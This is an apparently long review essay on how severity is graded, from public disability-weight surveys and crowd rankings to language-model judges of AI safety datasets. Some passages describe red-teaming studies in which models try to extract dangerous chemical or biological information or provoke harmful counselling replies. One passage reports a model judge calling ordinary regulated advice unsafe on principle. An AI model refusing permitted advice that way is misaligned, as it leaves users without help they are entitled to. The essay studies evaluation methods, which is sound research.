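### Members of the public compare illnesses

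The largest tests of paired comparison come from public health. Researchers who measure the burden of disease need a number, called a disability weight, for how bad it is to live with each condition. The weight runs from 0 for full health to 1 for a state equivalent to death, so a year with a condition weighted 0.2 counts as losing a fifth of a healthy year.

*A systematic literature review of disability weights measurement studies* (Charalampous, Polinder and colleagues, 2022) reports that ten health professionals valued 483 conditions for the Global Burden of Disease study of 1996. For the 2010 edition, the researchers surveyed more than 30,000 members of the public instead. Each participant read short descriptions of two imaginary people and said which one was healthier. The descriptions did not name the condition, so a dislocated shoulder became "a shoulder that is out of joint, causing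 pain and difficulty moving".

In *Assessing disability weights based on the responses of 30,660 people*, Haagsma, Maertens de Noordhout and colleagues (2015) repeated the survey online in Hungary, Italy, the Netherlands and Sweden. Most participants compared 15 pairs drawn from 255 states of health. People shown the same pair twice gave the same answer about three quarters of the time, compared with half for guessing. Despite this noise in individual answers, the scores calculated from different countries' answers correlated at 0.86 to 0.94. The final weights also looked sensible, rising from 0.07 for mild diarrhoea to 0.15 for moderate and 0.24 for severe.

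Comparing illnesses with each other doesn't show how far any of them is from full health or death. To measure that, the researchers asked participants to choose between two health programmes. One had saved 1,000 people from an illness that kills quickly, and the other had saved between 1,500 and 10,000 people from a lifelong condition. People should choose the second programme much more often when it helps 10,000 people than when it helps 1,500, but the share who chose it rose by only 12 percentage points among the least educated participants and 19 among the most educated, as if many had answered at random.

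Haagsma and colleagues therefore fitted their own scores to the 0-to-1 scale from the 2010 global study. For 141 of the 172 conditions that both studies described in the same words, the European weight fell within the global study's margin of error. This agreement is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers had used those same global weights to set their scale.

Nomura, Yamamoto and colleagues surveyed 37,318 people in Japan about 231 health states for *How do Japanese rate the severity of different diseases and injuries?* (2021) and ran into the same problem. About half the participants chose the second programme however bad the condition was, so the team also relied on data from 2010 to set the scale.

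The Japanese weights had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the global ones, but 55 of the 226 comparable weights (24.3 per cent) differed by more than a factor of two. The Japanese weight for a lost toe was 0.080, compared with 0.006 in the global set, and the weight for a moderate bout of infectious disease was 0.424, compared with 0.051.

Some of these gaps may reflect a real difference in outlook. Nomura and colleagues cite an earlier study of 14 countries in which Japanese participants also ranked amputation as relatively disabling. But nobody can say which set of weights is correct, because disability weights have no gold standard, as Charalampous and colleagues point out.

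Researchers can at least check whether the weights rise from the mild form of a condition to the severe form. In Japan, they did not for four of the 28 conditions with several levels. Moderate infectious disease, for instance, got a higher weight than severe infectious disease (0.242). Nomura and colleagues suspect that the Japanese translations blurred the difference between levels.

### How much of this success belongs to the experts?

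Researchers had already written down each disease's main symptoms and consequences, so the participants did not have to know them. Haagsma and colleagues consulted disease experts about the new descriptions.

The weights for hearing loss suggest that this help matters a great deal. The table combines figures from *Estimation of Disability Weights in the General Population of South Korea* (2016), *Letter to the editor* (Hampton, Haigh and colleagues, 2024), which discusses a Chinese survey of 468,541 people, and *Deriving disability weights for the Netherlands* (Haagsma and Charalampous, 2024).

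| Weight for hearing loss | Mild | Moderate | Severe | Profound | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global study, 2010 | 0.005 | 0.023 | 0.032 | 0.031 | 0.033 |
| Global study, 2013 | 0.010 | 0.027 | 0.158 | 0.204 | 0.215 |
| South Korea | 0.138 | 0.231 | 0.406 | 0.491 | 0.669 |
| China | 0.031 | 0.068 | 0.246 | 0.200 | 0.151 |
| Netherlands | 0.009 | 0.018 | 0.175 | 0.197 | 0.232 |

In the 2010 global study, complete deafness had a weight of only 0.033, hardly more than moderate hearing loss. Nomura and colleagues explain that researchers then reworded the descriptions of the worse stages to mention effects such as social isolation. By 2013, the weight for complete deafness was more than six times as high. The weights for mild and moderate hearing loss, whose descriptions mention no such effects, changed by at most 0.005. The 2013 weights also draw on new participants, so the wording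 may not explain the whole rise. Still, people apparently gave little thought to social isolation until the description mentioned it, even though everyone knows roughly what deafness is.

This makes the disability surveys a poor guide to how well untrained people can judge raw material. A worker who looks at a photograph of a retina has to notice a lesion, know what it leads to and then judge how bad that is. Someone who compares two descriptions only has to do the last part. A chatbot's reply is more like the photograph because it doesn't describe what might happen to someone who follows it. To measure how much the descriptions contribute, an experiment could have one group compare disease names and another compare descriptions, then check both rankings against a specialist's.

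Even a clear description does not guarantee the right order of severity. The Chinese participants read that people with complete hearing loss cannot hear even the loudest sounds, but their answers gave it a lower severity weight than severe hearing loss. The margins of error overlap, so the difference may be due to chance. Hampton and colleagues warn that researchers often use the weights without the margins of error, and that these weights imply no benefit from improving someone's hearing from complete to severe loss.

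Some other surveys found similar reversals. In the Dutch survey, severe dementia came out slightly milder than moderate dementia. In a poor community in South Africa, blindness came out milder than moderate vision impairment, according to *Disability weights from a household survey in a low socio-economic setting* (2016). The South Korean survey found no reversals among conditions with several levels of severity.

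Different groups of lay people tend to rank severity in much the same order. In the Dutch survey, rankings from groups that differed in age, sex, education or health all correlated above 0.95. Yet 54.3 per cent of the Dutch weights fell outside the margins of error of the earlier European weights. So a ranking can be stable within a country even when individual weights differ between surveys.

Lay people and professionals agree less well. *Review of disability weight studies* (2014) found three studies that asked both medical experts and the public, and two reported significant differences. In a study from Burkina Faso that Charalampous and colleagues describe, health professionals rated seven of nine conditions as slightly to moderately less severe than lay people did. The Burkina Faso researchers did not use paired comparisons, so their results can't show whether comparisons would have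 brought the two groups closer.

The public isn't necessarily wrong when its severity ratings differ from those of professionals. Disability weights help governments decide how to spend money on health, and Haagsma and Charalampous argue that the population's preferences should count in such decisions. The difference is a drawback only for someone who wants the crowd to reproduce the experts' scale.

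### Learners and teachers rank the same expressions

The best direct comparison of experts and non-experts comes from language teaching. *Crowdsourcing Relative Rankings of Multi-Word Expressions* (Alfter, Lindström Tiedemann and Volodina, 2021) divided 180 Swedish expressions, such as idioms and verb phrases, into three sets of 60. Participants saw four expressions at a time and picked the easiest and the hardest to understand. They included 27 people who spoke Swedish as a second language, 20 professionals such as teachers of Swedish, and three specialists in the six-level European scale of language proficiency.

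In the three sets, the second-language speakers' rankings correlated with the professionals' at 0.92 to 0.95 and with the specialists' at 0.81 to 0.93. The three specialists also assigned each expression directly to a level. They agreed exactly on only 13 to 22 per cent of the expressions, and to within one level on 58 to 65 per cent.

Alfter and colleagues conclude that comparison is clearly the better method and that it doesn't require expert knowledge. But the gap between the two methods is smaller than it looks from these figures, because the high correlations are between rankings that pool several people's votes, while the low agreement is between individuals who had to name the same level. For the specialists' comparisons taken one person at a time, the correlations were between 0.58 and 0.86. None of the second-language speakers assigned levels directly, so we don't know whether comparison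 helped them.

The participants were also unusually well informed for non-experts. Someone who has learned Swedish knows from experience which expressions are hard for learners, whereas crowd workers have no comparable experience of eye disease. Participants could also click on an expression to see its definition.

The rankings did not show where one level ends and the next begins, as Alfter and colleagues acknowledge. Comparing the expressions also took about 1.6 to 16 times as long as assigning levels, depending on the specialist and the set.

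*Ruddit* (2021) applied best-worst scaling to harmful content, using annotators' answers to score a dataset of Reddit comments for offensiveness. To test the scores, the researchers divided the answers into two halves, calculated a separate set of scores from each half and correlated the two sets. The correlation, known as split-half reliability, was about 0.88.

A second crowd of the same kind would therefore give the comments similar scores, though a specialist might score them differently.

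### Ten questions instead of one

Raters can also answer several narrow questions about an item, and a statistical model can then estimate its severity from their answers. In *Measuring a hate speech spectrum with faceted Rasch item response theory*, Kennedy, Bacon and colleagues did this for 50,070 comments from YouTube, Twitter and Reddit. They defined eight levels of speech about social groups, from supportive comments through neutral ones to hostility, dehumanisation, calls for violence and support for genocide. The 11,143 Mechanical Turk workers answered ten questions with ordered options, such as whether the comment was respectful, insulting or violent, rather than placing comments on this scale themselves.

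The researchers combined the answers with a Rasch model, a type of model that originally served to mark tests. In its simplest form, a person's chance of answering a test question correctly depends only on the person's ability minus the question's difficulty. The version for hate speech has four terms:

log(*p*ₖ / *p*ₖ₋₁) = *θ* − *δ* − *α* − *τ*ₖ

The left side is the log odds that a rater chooses grade *k* instead of the grade just below it. On the right side, *θ* is the severity of the comment, *δ* is the difficulty of the question, *α* is the strictness of the rater and *τ*ₖ is the difficulty of the step up to grade *k*. A question is difficult if only very hateful comments get high grades on it. A strict rater gives high grades sparingly, as a strict examiner does, and so is slow to call a comment hateful.

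For example, an average rater (*α* = 0) might grade a comment with a severity of 1.5, where the step difficulty is 0. If the question about insults has a difficulty of 0, the log odds are 1.5, and the rater has an 82 per cent chance of choosing the higher of the two grades. If the question about genocide has a difficulty of 2.5, the log odds are −1 and the chance is 27 per cent. For a stricter rater (*α* = 1), the chances fall to 62 and 12 per cent.

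The computer estimates all the terms together from the grades. Questions about insults separate mildly hostile comments from neutral ones well, and questions about genocide separate the worst comments from the merely violent ones. If four strict raters happen to grade a comment, the correction raises its score.

The researchers needed the workers' judgments to overlap so they could tell whether a worker's scores reflected strictness or a batch of harmless comments. Each worker judged 20 new comments and six from a shared reference set that covered the whole range of severity, and at least four workers judged every comment. A worker earned $7 for the 26 comments, so four sets of answers for one new comment cost about $1.40.

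The severity scores had a reliability of 94 per cent, so random error accounted for only about 6 per cent of their variation. This reliability is enough to separate five or six levels of severity, somewhat fewer than the eight the researchers had defined but still many more than the two in a yes-or-no label.

The reliability may be somewhat overstated. Kennedy and colleagues deliberately chose many supportive and very hateful comments, and a wide range makes any set of scores more reliable. Each worker also answered all ten questions about a comment in one sitting, so a worker who found the comment disgusting may have let that reaction shape every answer. The answers about violence and genocide, for instance, correlated at 0.93.

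As in *Ruddit*, reliability is limited evidence of validity here because, as Kennedy and colleagues note, several raters can agree on a biased assessment. Their scores correlated at 0.66 with an outside measure, an existing toxicity classifier from the company Jigsaw, but toxicity and hatred of a group are different things. They did not compare their scores with grades from specialists.

The correction can't remove a bias that all the raters share, because adding 1 to the severity of every comment and 1 to the strictness of every rater leaves every probability in the formula unchanged. Researchers can therefore learn from the data whether one rater is stricter than the others, but not whether the whole crowd is too strict. The same is true when they use the model to analyse grades from language models.

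A bias that affects only one kind of comment does more damage. If most workers miss the meaning of a coded phrase, the comments that contain it get low severity scores and are ranked too low. Kennedy and colleagues marked known slurs for the workers, which may have prevented some of these mistakes.

### Giving better raters more weight

Brady and colleagues (2017) used a Rasch model to measure workers' skill instead of their strictness. The workers judged 1,200 retinal photographs as normal or abnormal. The researchers used the expert labels for half of the photographs to estimate each worker's skill, then gave the better workers more weight when combining the votes on the other 600. Because the workers judged only whether a photograph was abnormal, the results can't show whether the method improves severity grades.

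| Method, on the second 600 photographs | Photographs right | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote of the original ten workers | 74.0% | 0.74 |
| Weighted vote | 80.7% | 0.82 |
| Score without weights | – | 0.89 |
| Score with weights | 85.0% at the best threshold | 0.91 |

The Rasch model's weighting accounts for little of the improvement in AUC from 0.74 to 0.91. The score without weights already had an AUC of 0.889, and weighting raised it to 0.908. Unlike a majority vote, which reduces ten opinions to a single yes or no, a score distinguishes a narrow majority from a unanimous one. Brady and colleagues had also collected more votes in the meantime, which may have helped. The 85 per cent figure is somewhat optimistic because they chose the threshold using the same photographs they tested it on.

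Weighting can't help when nearly everyone is wrong. For each of the 20 hardest photographs, at most two of up to 30 workers gave the right answer. Most of these eyes counted as normal in the study but had a visible oddity, such as a patch of wasted tissue or a mole-like spot, and the workers called them abnormal. Some had a few microaneurysms, which the researchers treated as clinically insignificant. In those cases, the workers may have seen the signs correctly but applied a different cut point.

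Weighting made a much bigger difference in a task where some workers were far better than others. In Zlabinger, Sabou and colleagues (2020), in *DEXA*, workers read sentences from reports of clinical trials and highlighted the words that described the participants, the treatments or the outcomes. This is a labelling task without any grades, but the results separate the effects of adding raters, weighting them and showing them expert examples:

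| Kappa with the expert labels | Participants | Treatments | Outcomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary instructions, majority of 3 workers | 0.70 | 0.46 | 0.35 |
| Ordinary instructions, majority of all workers | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.31 |
| Ordinary instructions, all workers, weighted | 0.87 | 0.63 | 0.68 |
| Matching expert examples, majority of 3 workers | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.69 |

With ordinary instructions, about 11 workers labelled each sentence. Counting all their votes equally gave a small gain over using three of them for participants, but was otherwise no better, and was slightly worse for outcomes. Weighting the votes with Dawid and Skene's method raised the kappa for outcomes from 0.31 to 0.68.

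The method uses no expert labels, so it could succeed only because the more accurate workers tended to agree with one another. Statistical correction can therefore sometimes fix an error that most workers make, provided that a consistent minority gets it right. Brady and colleagues' hardest photographs had hardly any such minority.

### Anchor items and expert examples

Comparisons and Rasch models don't supply fixed points on the severity scale, but experts can, by grading some items, called anchors, that the crowd also rates. Suppose that on a scale from 0 (none) to 3 (severe), the crowd's average scores for anchors that experts graded none, mild, moderate and severe are 0, 0.6, 1.2 and 1.8. The crowd has the order right but uses too little of the scale. Researchers could put the grade boundaries halfway between these averages, at 0.3, 0.9 and 1.5. A new item that the crowd scores at 1.7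 would then count as severe, whereas rounding to the nearest whole number would make it moderate.

Now suppose that severe cases of one kind, such as eyes with faint new vessels, also average 0.6. The crowd then scores them the same as mild cases, so no boundary can separate the two. Anchors can correct a scale that is too low, too high or too narrow, but they can't correct a mistake about the order. They can reveal one only if they include cases of the kind that the crowd gets wrong.

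The projects that used or proposed anchors did not test them this way. Kennedy and colleagues used reference comments to link the raters to one another, but not to tie the scores to expert grades. Alfter and colleagues suggest adding expressions of known level to a ranking to find where each level begins, but leave this to future work.

The South Korean disability survey included fixed points by adding "full health" and "being dead" to the states that people compared. This avoided the question about health programmes that had failed in Europe and Japan. It also produced results very different from the 2013 global weights. Complete hearing loss got 0.669, about three times its global weight, and mild hearing loss got almost 14 times its global weight. Without a gold standard, we can't say which scale is better, but the choice of fixed points may matter as much as who compares the states.

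Expert examples can also help while workers are labelling. Most projects show everyone the same few examples, which tend to cover common cases. Zlabinger and colleagues instead showed workers each new sentence beside the three most similar in meaning, which a computer chose from 1,636 expert-labelled sentences. Individual workers' agreement with the experts averaged a kappa of 0.68, compared with 0.40 for workers given ordinary instructions. A majority vote of only three such workers did about as well on outcomes as the weighted votes of all the others, and better on treatments (last row of the table).

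The researchers reused the comparison group's answers from an earlier project, in which 403 workers used a different interface. Only 26 workers saw the matching examples. Because workers were not randomly assigned to the two groups, some of the gap could come from one group having better workers.

Workers found at least one of the three examples useful for 64 to 78 per cent of the sentences, depending on the task, and agreed more with the experts on those sentences. The examples may not have caused the higher agreement, since sentences that closely match an expert example may also be more typical and easier.

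It is uncertain whether the same method would work for severity. Two chatbot replies about a medicine can be almost identical except for the dose, and one may be harmless while the other could kill. A search for similar wording would present the harmless reply as a guide to the severity of the lethal one. Searching for replies with similar consequences might solve this, but someone would first have to know the consequences.

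Training had mixed results in the earlier studies. It worked most clearly when researchers taught people a specific sign, such as glaucoma damage to the optic disc or the critical view of safety in gallbladder surgery. Matching expert examples may work for a similar reason, because they show a worker how an expert handled the same difficulty.

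## Do language models used as raters grade severity reliably?

Many recent AI safety datasets take their severity grades from a language-model judge, a model instructed to rate content in place of a human annotator. A judge costs much less than a crowd, and researchers sometimes combine several models' ratings of the same item, as they would with people's. Like crowds, models may rank items correctly but grade them too high or too low, or they may share a bias that averaging does not remove.

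### High scores on both scales

The best test of a language model's ratings against specialists' comes from *FUSE* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), which measures how readily AI models give out dangerous chemical and biological information. *FUSE* used OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini as the judge. On scales from 0 to 100, it scored conversations for how well a model resisted repeated attempts to extract such information ("defence"), and single answers for how much practical help they would give someone with harmful aims ("harm"). Three specialists in chemical and biological safety then scored 50 of the conversations and 50 of the answers without seeing the judge's scores.

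| | Defence (higher is safer) | Harm (higher is worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement among the experts (intraclass correlation) | 0.91 | 0.85 |
| Judge's rank correlation with the experts' average | 0.78 | 0.63 |
| Judge's agreement with the experts' average (intraclass correlation) | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| Experts' average score | 58.7 | 42.0 |
| Judge's average score | 82.5 | 60.4 |
| Median gap on items the experts called safe | +3.5 | +31.7 |
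| Median gap on items the experts called borderline | +33.2 | +25.5 |
| Median gap on items the experts called unsafe | +46.0 | +2.3 |

Noise in the experts' scores explains little of the judge's shortfall, because the experts agreed closely with each other. By the formula for averaged experts, a perfect judge could have reached a correlation of about 0.97 on either scale. This judge reached 0.78 for safety and 0.63 for harm. If the scores are roughly normally distributed, it would agree with the experts about which of two random conversations is safer 79 per cent of the time, and about which of two answers is more harmful 72 per cent of the time. It therefore recovered much of the experts' ordering, though the harm correlation is uncertain, with a confidence interval from 0.38 to 0.79.

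The judge's scores were well above the experts', by 23.8 points for defence and 18.4 points for harm. Because a high defence score is good and a high harm score is bad, the judge rated the conversations as safer and the answers as more dangerous than the experts did.

Jin and colleagues describe these as failures in opposite directions, but both could occur because the judge rarely gives low scores. That would explain why, on each scale, its scores differ most from the experts' where the experts' scores are lowest. On the defence scale, the worst conversations get the lowest scores, so the judge was least accurate on the cases that matter most.

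Subtracting 23.8 points from every defence score would correct the average, but the typical safe conversation would end up about 20 points too low and the typical unsafe one about 22 points too high. A conversion fitted to the experts' scores can do better because it can change different parts of the scale by different amounts. When Jin and colleagues applied one to the harm scores of the 12 AI models they tested, the models' averages fell from 69–78 to 52–56, and their order stayed nearly the same. But no conversion removes the scatter in the judge's scores. For a single conversation, the judge's score could plausibly be anywhere from 28 points below the experts' average to 75 points above it.

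The judge also sorted the conversations into safe, borderline and unsafe, and it seems to have come closer to the experts' standard here than when it scored conversations on a long scale. For the three categories, its kappa with the experts was 0.52, compared with 0.71 among the experts themselves. For the scores, the intraclass correlations were 0.51 and 0.91. Kappa and intraclass correlation are different measures, so the two gaps aren't strictly comparable.

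GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, and current models may well grade better. It remains relevant because researchers still use it and the larger GPT-4o to label new safety datasets.

### What does a panel of models average out?

Five models from other companies rescored 360 of the answers for harm. GPT-4o-mini scored answers written by OpenAI's GPT models 7.9 points above the other judges' average, but scored answers from other companies' models only 1.4 to 2.6 points above it. Using a mixed panel of judges would reduce the effect of such a difference on the combined score.

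The same figures suggest that using a panel of models would not correct the overly high scores. If the differences were similar for the 50 answers that the experts scored, the other five judges would have scored them about 10 to 17 points too high on average, compared with 18 for GPT-4o-mini. Models from six different developers would therefore share most of the error.

*StereoTales* (Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues, 2026) makes a much larger comparison, but its human raters were members of the public instead of specialists. The researchers had 23 models write about 650,000 short stories and found 1,580 pairs of traits that appeared together unusually often, such as being Jewish and having a high income. The same models and 247 people in the UK then rated, from 1 to 5, how far they agreed that each pairing reinforces a harmful stereotype.

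| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Typical spread of ratings for one pairing (standard deviation) | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| Ratings that used the lowest grade | about 14% | about 14% |
| Ratings that used the highest grade | 5.2% | 1.7% |
| Spread of the pairings' average ratings (standard deviation) | 0.59 | 0.76 |

The models agreed with one another more than people did, and they gave the top grade, 5, only a third as often. They gave the bottom grade as often as people did, so they were not avoiding extremes in general. Although the models hardly ever gave a 5, their average ratings were more spread out than people's (last row). This is because people disagreed more, and when people disagree about a pairing, their high and low ratings average to something in the middle.

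Averaging all 23 models' ratings helped a little, giving a correlation of 0.64 with people's average ratings, compared with 0.46 to 0.59 for individual models. If a typical model's correlation with people's averages is 0.55, a gain this small implies that the models' ratings correlate with one another at about 0.7. Averaging even an unlimited number of such models would then reach only about 0.65. People's averages are also noisy because each pairing got about eight ratings, but that noise alone would still allow a correlation of about 0.8.

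Combining ratings from a panel of models can remove some of their errors. Google's models were generally lenient and most of OpenAI's were harsher, so their differences partly cancel out. But after Le Jeune and colleagues adjusted for each model's overall harshness, models from American, European and Chinese developers alike rated stereotypes about age, education, income, religion and immigration status as less harmful than people did, and stereotypes about gender as slightly more harmful. These differences were small, at most about 0.3 points on the five-point scale, but adding more models to the panel would not remove them.

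Le Jeune and colleagues suggest that the models share these tendencies because developers train them on similar, mostly English text and steer them towards broadly Western norms. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. The human panel was about 90 per cent White and entirely British, so a panel from elsewhere might have disagreed with the models about different traits.

### Quick to call it hate speech, slow to call it violent

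Models can also be too lenient and too harsh within one set of ratings. Sachdeva and Boudol (2026), in *Rating the Raters*, gave nine language models the ten questions that Kennedy and colleagues used to measure hate speech, and analysed the answers with the same type of Rasch model.

Severity scores based on the models' answers put the 5,990 comments in nearly the same order as scores based on people's answers, with a rank correlation of 0.92. The comments varied widely in severity, which made this agreement easier to reach.

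Sachdeva and Boudol compared the models' strictness with people's on 70 comments, each rated by more than 200 people. All nine models tended to rate comments as more hateful than the median person did. Relative to their overall strictness, all nine were especially likely to call a comment hate speech, but they were generally less likely to say that it dehumanised people, called for violence or supported genocide. The comments with the largest disagreements suggest that the models interpreted the questions about extreme content more literally than people did and applied the general label "hate speech" more broadly.

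A dataset builder who relied on these models would probably label more comments as hateful than a crowd would, but would find fewer at the violent end of the scale than the models' high overall rate of flagging would suggest. The models were not necessarily wrong, since they were compared with a crowd of Mechanical Turk workers, and a specialist might prefer the literal reading of "calls for violence".

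The models also had trouble with the middle of the scale. Most questions had five possible answers, and each step up should require a more severe comment than the step before. On the questions about dehumanisation, violence and genocide, some steps were out of order. In a Rasch model, this means at least one of the middle answers is never the most likely, at any level of severity.

This problem did not show in the models' agreement with one another. Alpha for the question about violence was 0.76, which would normally be respectable. The problem also affects human raters, because the researchers had to reduce the same three questions to two answer options each before people's ratings fitted the scale properly.

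The order of the questions also affected the grades. When Sachdeva and Boudol reversed the order of the ten questions, so that genocide came first, most models became less likely to choose answers indicating hate. For GPT-OSS 120B, the odds of choosing the higher of two neighbouring grades fell by almost half. The change was statistically significant only for the four models that scored lowest on a general test of capability, so question order may matter less for stronger models.

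The models' grades also varied with the group a comment targeted. All nine models graded comments targeting Muslims higher than the comments' severity scores predicted, while most graded comments targeting gay people lower than predicted. If the higher grades for comments targeting Muslims are an error, a panel of these models would not correct it, because all nine share it.

### Models can disagree about yes or no

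Language models used as raters have other difficulties besides finding the right grade. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) asked six models yes-or-no questions about a chatbot's replies, including whether each reply was safe. One set of 300 replies concerned advice in regulated fields such as finance, or automated decisions such as hiring. Another set of 56 concerned violence, self-harm, crime and similar subjects.

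| Question about the reply, in English | Regulated advice and decisions | Violence and similar subjects |
|---|---|---|
| Is it safe? | alpha −0.04 (74% raw agreement) | alpha 0.60 (92%) |
| Is it a refusal? | alpha 0.40 (99.8%) | alpha 0.90 (95%) |

On advice and decisions, the models agreed about safety no more than chance would predict. Much of the disagreement came from Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5, which rated most of these replies unsafe. Its stated reason was that a chatbot should not give such advice at all. The other five models rated most of the replies safe. The low alpha therefore seems to reflect disagreement about whether chatbots should give such advice more than random error.

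A majority vote would hide this difference. With five models on one side, the panel's label would nearly always be "safe", and whether that is right depends on the chatbot operator's policy. The crowd in DICES had the same problem with the fireworks conversation, which broke a rule that most raters couldn't have known. Adding more models would show which rule is more common among models, but not which one the labels are supposed to follow.

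Individual models were not always consistent either. Vishnubhotla and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini reword each reply about advice or decisions in ten ways without changing the content. GPT-4o-mini had also written the replies and was one of the six judges. Across the versions, each judge's agreement with itself about safety ranged from an alpha of 0.08 to 0.65. The lowest values arose partly because nearly every answer was "safe", and the model with an alpha of 0.08 gave matching answers 98 per cent of the time. But Claude Haiku 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash gave matching answers only 85 and 78 per cent of the time. In one case, Gemini called an English reply safe but its Hindi translation unsafe for lacking warnings that the English version also lacked.

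The study had no human labels, so it can't show which models were right. But its results are evidence against the idea that models detect harm reliably and have trouble only with grading its severity.

### Five grades, checked with yes or no

Researchers who use a model to grade severity often compare some of its output with human labels, but the comparison may not test the grades. Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues (2026), in *MHSafeEval*, had GPT-4o-mini play clients in therapy and try to draw harmful replies from eight AI counsellors. It then graded the replies from 1 (completely safe) to 5 (severe harm). To check the grades, two people with postgraduate training in counselling or psychology read 100 dialogues and said whether each was harmful. For the comparison, the researchers counted any GPT-4o-mini grade of 2 or more as "harmful".

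This tests only the boundary between 1 and 2. Replacing every 2, 3, 4 and 5 with a random number from 2 to 5 would not change the agreement figures. The experts gave about 200 verdicts. If they had graded the dialogues from 1 to 5 instead, the same number of judgements would have tested all four boundaries.

Even on whether harm was present, the judge was less reliable than its raw agreement with the experts suggests. It agreed with the two experts on 87 and 80 per cent of dialogues, but kappa was only 0.33 and 0.39. Most of the dialogues were harmful, and the judge flagged nearly all dialogues. Judging by the published percentages, it correctly cleared only 4 of the 9 dialogues that the first expert considered harmless, and 9 of the 23 that the second did. The threshold probably contributed to this over-flagging, because Lee and colleagues count grade 2, which means "minimal concern", as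 a clinically significant failure. Their headline finding, that 91 to nearly 100 per cent of attempts to draw out harm succeeded, depends on the same threshold.

A second judge, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, regraded the replies. It agreed with GPT-4o-mini about whether a reply was harmful between 41 and 62 per cent of the time, depending on which model had played the counsellor. Lee and colleagues compared the judges to check whether GPT-4o-mini treated OpenAI's models differently, and found no sign that it did. They attribute the remaining disagreement to differences in how the counsellors behaved, but both judges rated the same replies, so they must have applied different standards.

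In *MME-Safety*, Shi, Lyu and colleagues (2026) had people check severity. Their dataset has 3,801 pairs of an image and a request, such as a picture of a bar with a question about improper ways to make money there. GPT-4o scored the possible harm from 0 to 10, and the researchers grouped the scores into no, low, medium and high harm. GPT-4o scored only the most explicit versions of each request, and the researchers gave the disguised versions the same score because the underlying intention was the same. One wrong score could therefore produce up to six wrong labels.

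Thirty-five annotators each labelled 20 random samples. Their majority vote matched GPT-4o's severity level 93.9 per cent of the time, with a kappa of 0.90. This is by far the best result for a model's severity grades in any of these studies. Shi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o's judgement is comparable to human experts'.

The evidence does not fully support this conclusion. Shi and colleagues describe the annotators only as "qualified", so they may not have been safety specialists, and give no figure for how well they agreed. The task was also easier than grading a chatbot's answer. Most people can see that building a nuclear weapon (10) is worse than overcharging in a bar (3), but judging a technical answer requires knowing whether its instructions would work.

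It is also unclear whether the annotators tested the severity levels themselves or only their order. For scores of how harmful a model's response was, Shi and colleagues compared how GPT-4o and people ranked pairs of responses, to avoid differences in how they used the scale. If they checked the dataset's severity levels in the same way, the kappa of 0.90 shows that GPT-4o got the order right. The kappa would have been the same if GPT-4o had scored every item two points too high, which is the kind of error GPT-4o-mini made when specialists checked the level of its scores.

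## How should graded AI safety labels be built and checked?

Several large safety datasets include severity grades. Their builders usually explain the scale in detail but publish little about how well the grades match those of independent specialists.

### Who assigns the grades now?

In *PKU-SafeRLHF*, Ji, Hong and colleagues (2024) labelled 265,000 pairs of a question and a chatbot's answer as safe or as minor, moderate or severe harm. Minor harm is slight, lawful and manageable without outside help. Moderate harm requires professionals or the government to step in, and severe harm affects whole groups and takes national or international resources to repair. By these definitions, an answer that leads to one person's death counts as moderate. Many people would presumably call it severe, so a crowd grading without these definitions could disagree with the dataset's labels even if it foresaw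 the consequences correctly.

GPT-4 suggested and explained labels, which a team of more than 28 annotators used to make their own decisions. Ji and colleagues chose this method because people's labels had varied a lot in earlier work, even after extensive training. Crowd workers, quality controllers, managers, researchers and GPT-4 agreed with one another 82 to 88 per cent of the time. This is weak evidence about severity, because the figures are not split by grade and seeing the same suggestions may partly explain the annotators' agreement. None of the groups consisted of specialists in particular harms. Annotators also had to set aside questions that need expert knowledge of fields such as finance or physics, so the dataset probably contains few of the harms that a crowd would find hardest to grade.

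The instructions also apply the scale inconsistently. They limit minor harm to lawful acts, but they give a minor grade to an answer that recommends beating a schoolmate with an iron rod, on the grounds that the injuries are unlikely to be life-threatening.

A classifier trained on the labels detected 94 per cent of the harmful pairs but recognised only 64 per cent of the severe ones as severe. Inconsistent labels could explain the lower figure, but so could a shortage of severe examples or the limits of the classifier.

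The same group then extended the three levels to questions about images in a new dataset, BeaverTails-V (Ji, Chen and colleagues, 2025, *Safe RLHF-V*). The group found that annotators focused on different parts of an image and labelled it inconsistently, and introduced the levels partly to reduce this problem. It also scores answers from −3 to 3, but only the negative half of that scale measures harm. A bare refusal gets 0, and a refusal with a thorough explanation can get 3. Researchers still train models on this dataset, including for *Priority-Preserving Advantage Aggregation for Multi-Reward Policy Optimization* (2026). No published study seems to compare either dataset's severity grades with those of independent specialists.

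Microsoft's moderation service, Azure AI Content Safety, grades text from 0 to 7 for hate, violence, sexual content and self-harm. Hu, Wei and Atluri (2026), in *From Prompt Risk to Response Risk*, merged the eight levels into four (safe, low, medium and high) and used these to grade 1,250 prompts and the chatbots' replies. Two annotators independently labelled 571 of these records, and two more reviewers helped them settle their disagreements. One annotator then labelled the other 679. Here too, there seems to be no published figure for how often the two annotators agreed at first.

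Grades on the Azure scale depend partly on how much detail a text contains. In one of Hu and colleagues' examples, a reply about bondage equipment got the highest grade for sexual content because its instructions were so detailed, even though most of them explained how to avoid injury. That grade may suit a policy on sexual content, but would be a misleading measure of danger.

Hu and colleagues also had GPT-5 grade the replies using the public description of the scale. It made 329 errors, 309 of them about whether a reply was harmful at all. This split makes its grading of severity look better than it was, because only 146 of the 5,000 labels (four per reply) were harmful. GPT-5 detected 70 of those and gave 20 of the 70 the wrong grade.

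MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* uses a language model to rate reported AI incidents for ten kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), though the data also contain zeros. In *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (2025), Mylius, who developed the tool, estimated from spot checks that about 20 per cent of incidents had a rating one or two points away from a person's.

For MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently rated ten incidents, and their weighted kappa for severity was only 0.31. Several language models agreed with the reviewers' later consensus at least that well, and MIT concludes that models can approach the reliability of expert review. But 0.31 is a low standard, and even Claude Haiku 4.5, which was among the models that most clearly exceeded it, gave matching answers only 69 per cent of the time on average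 when it classified the same incident repeatedly.

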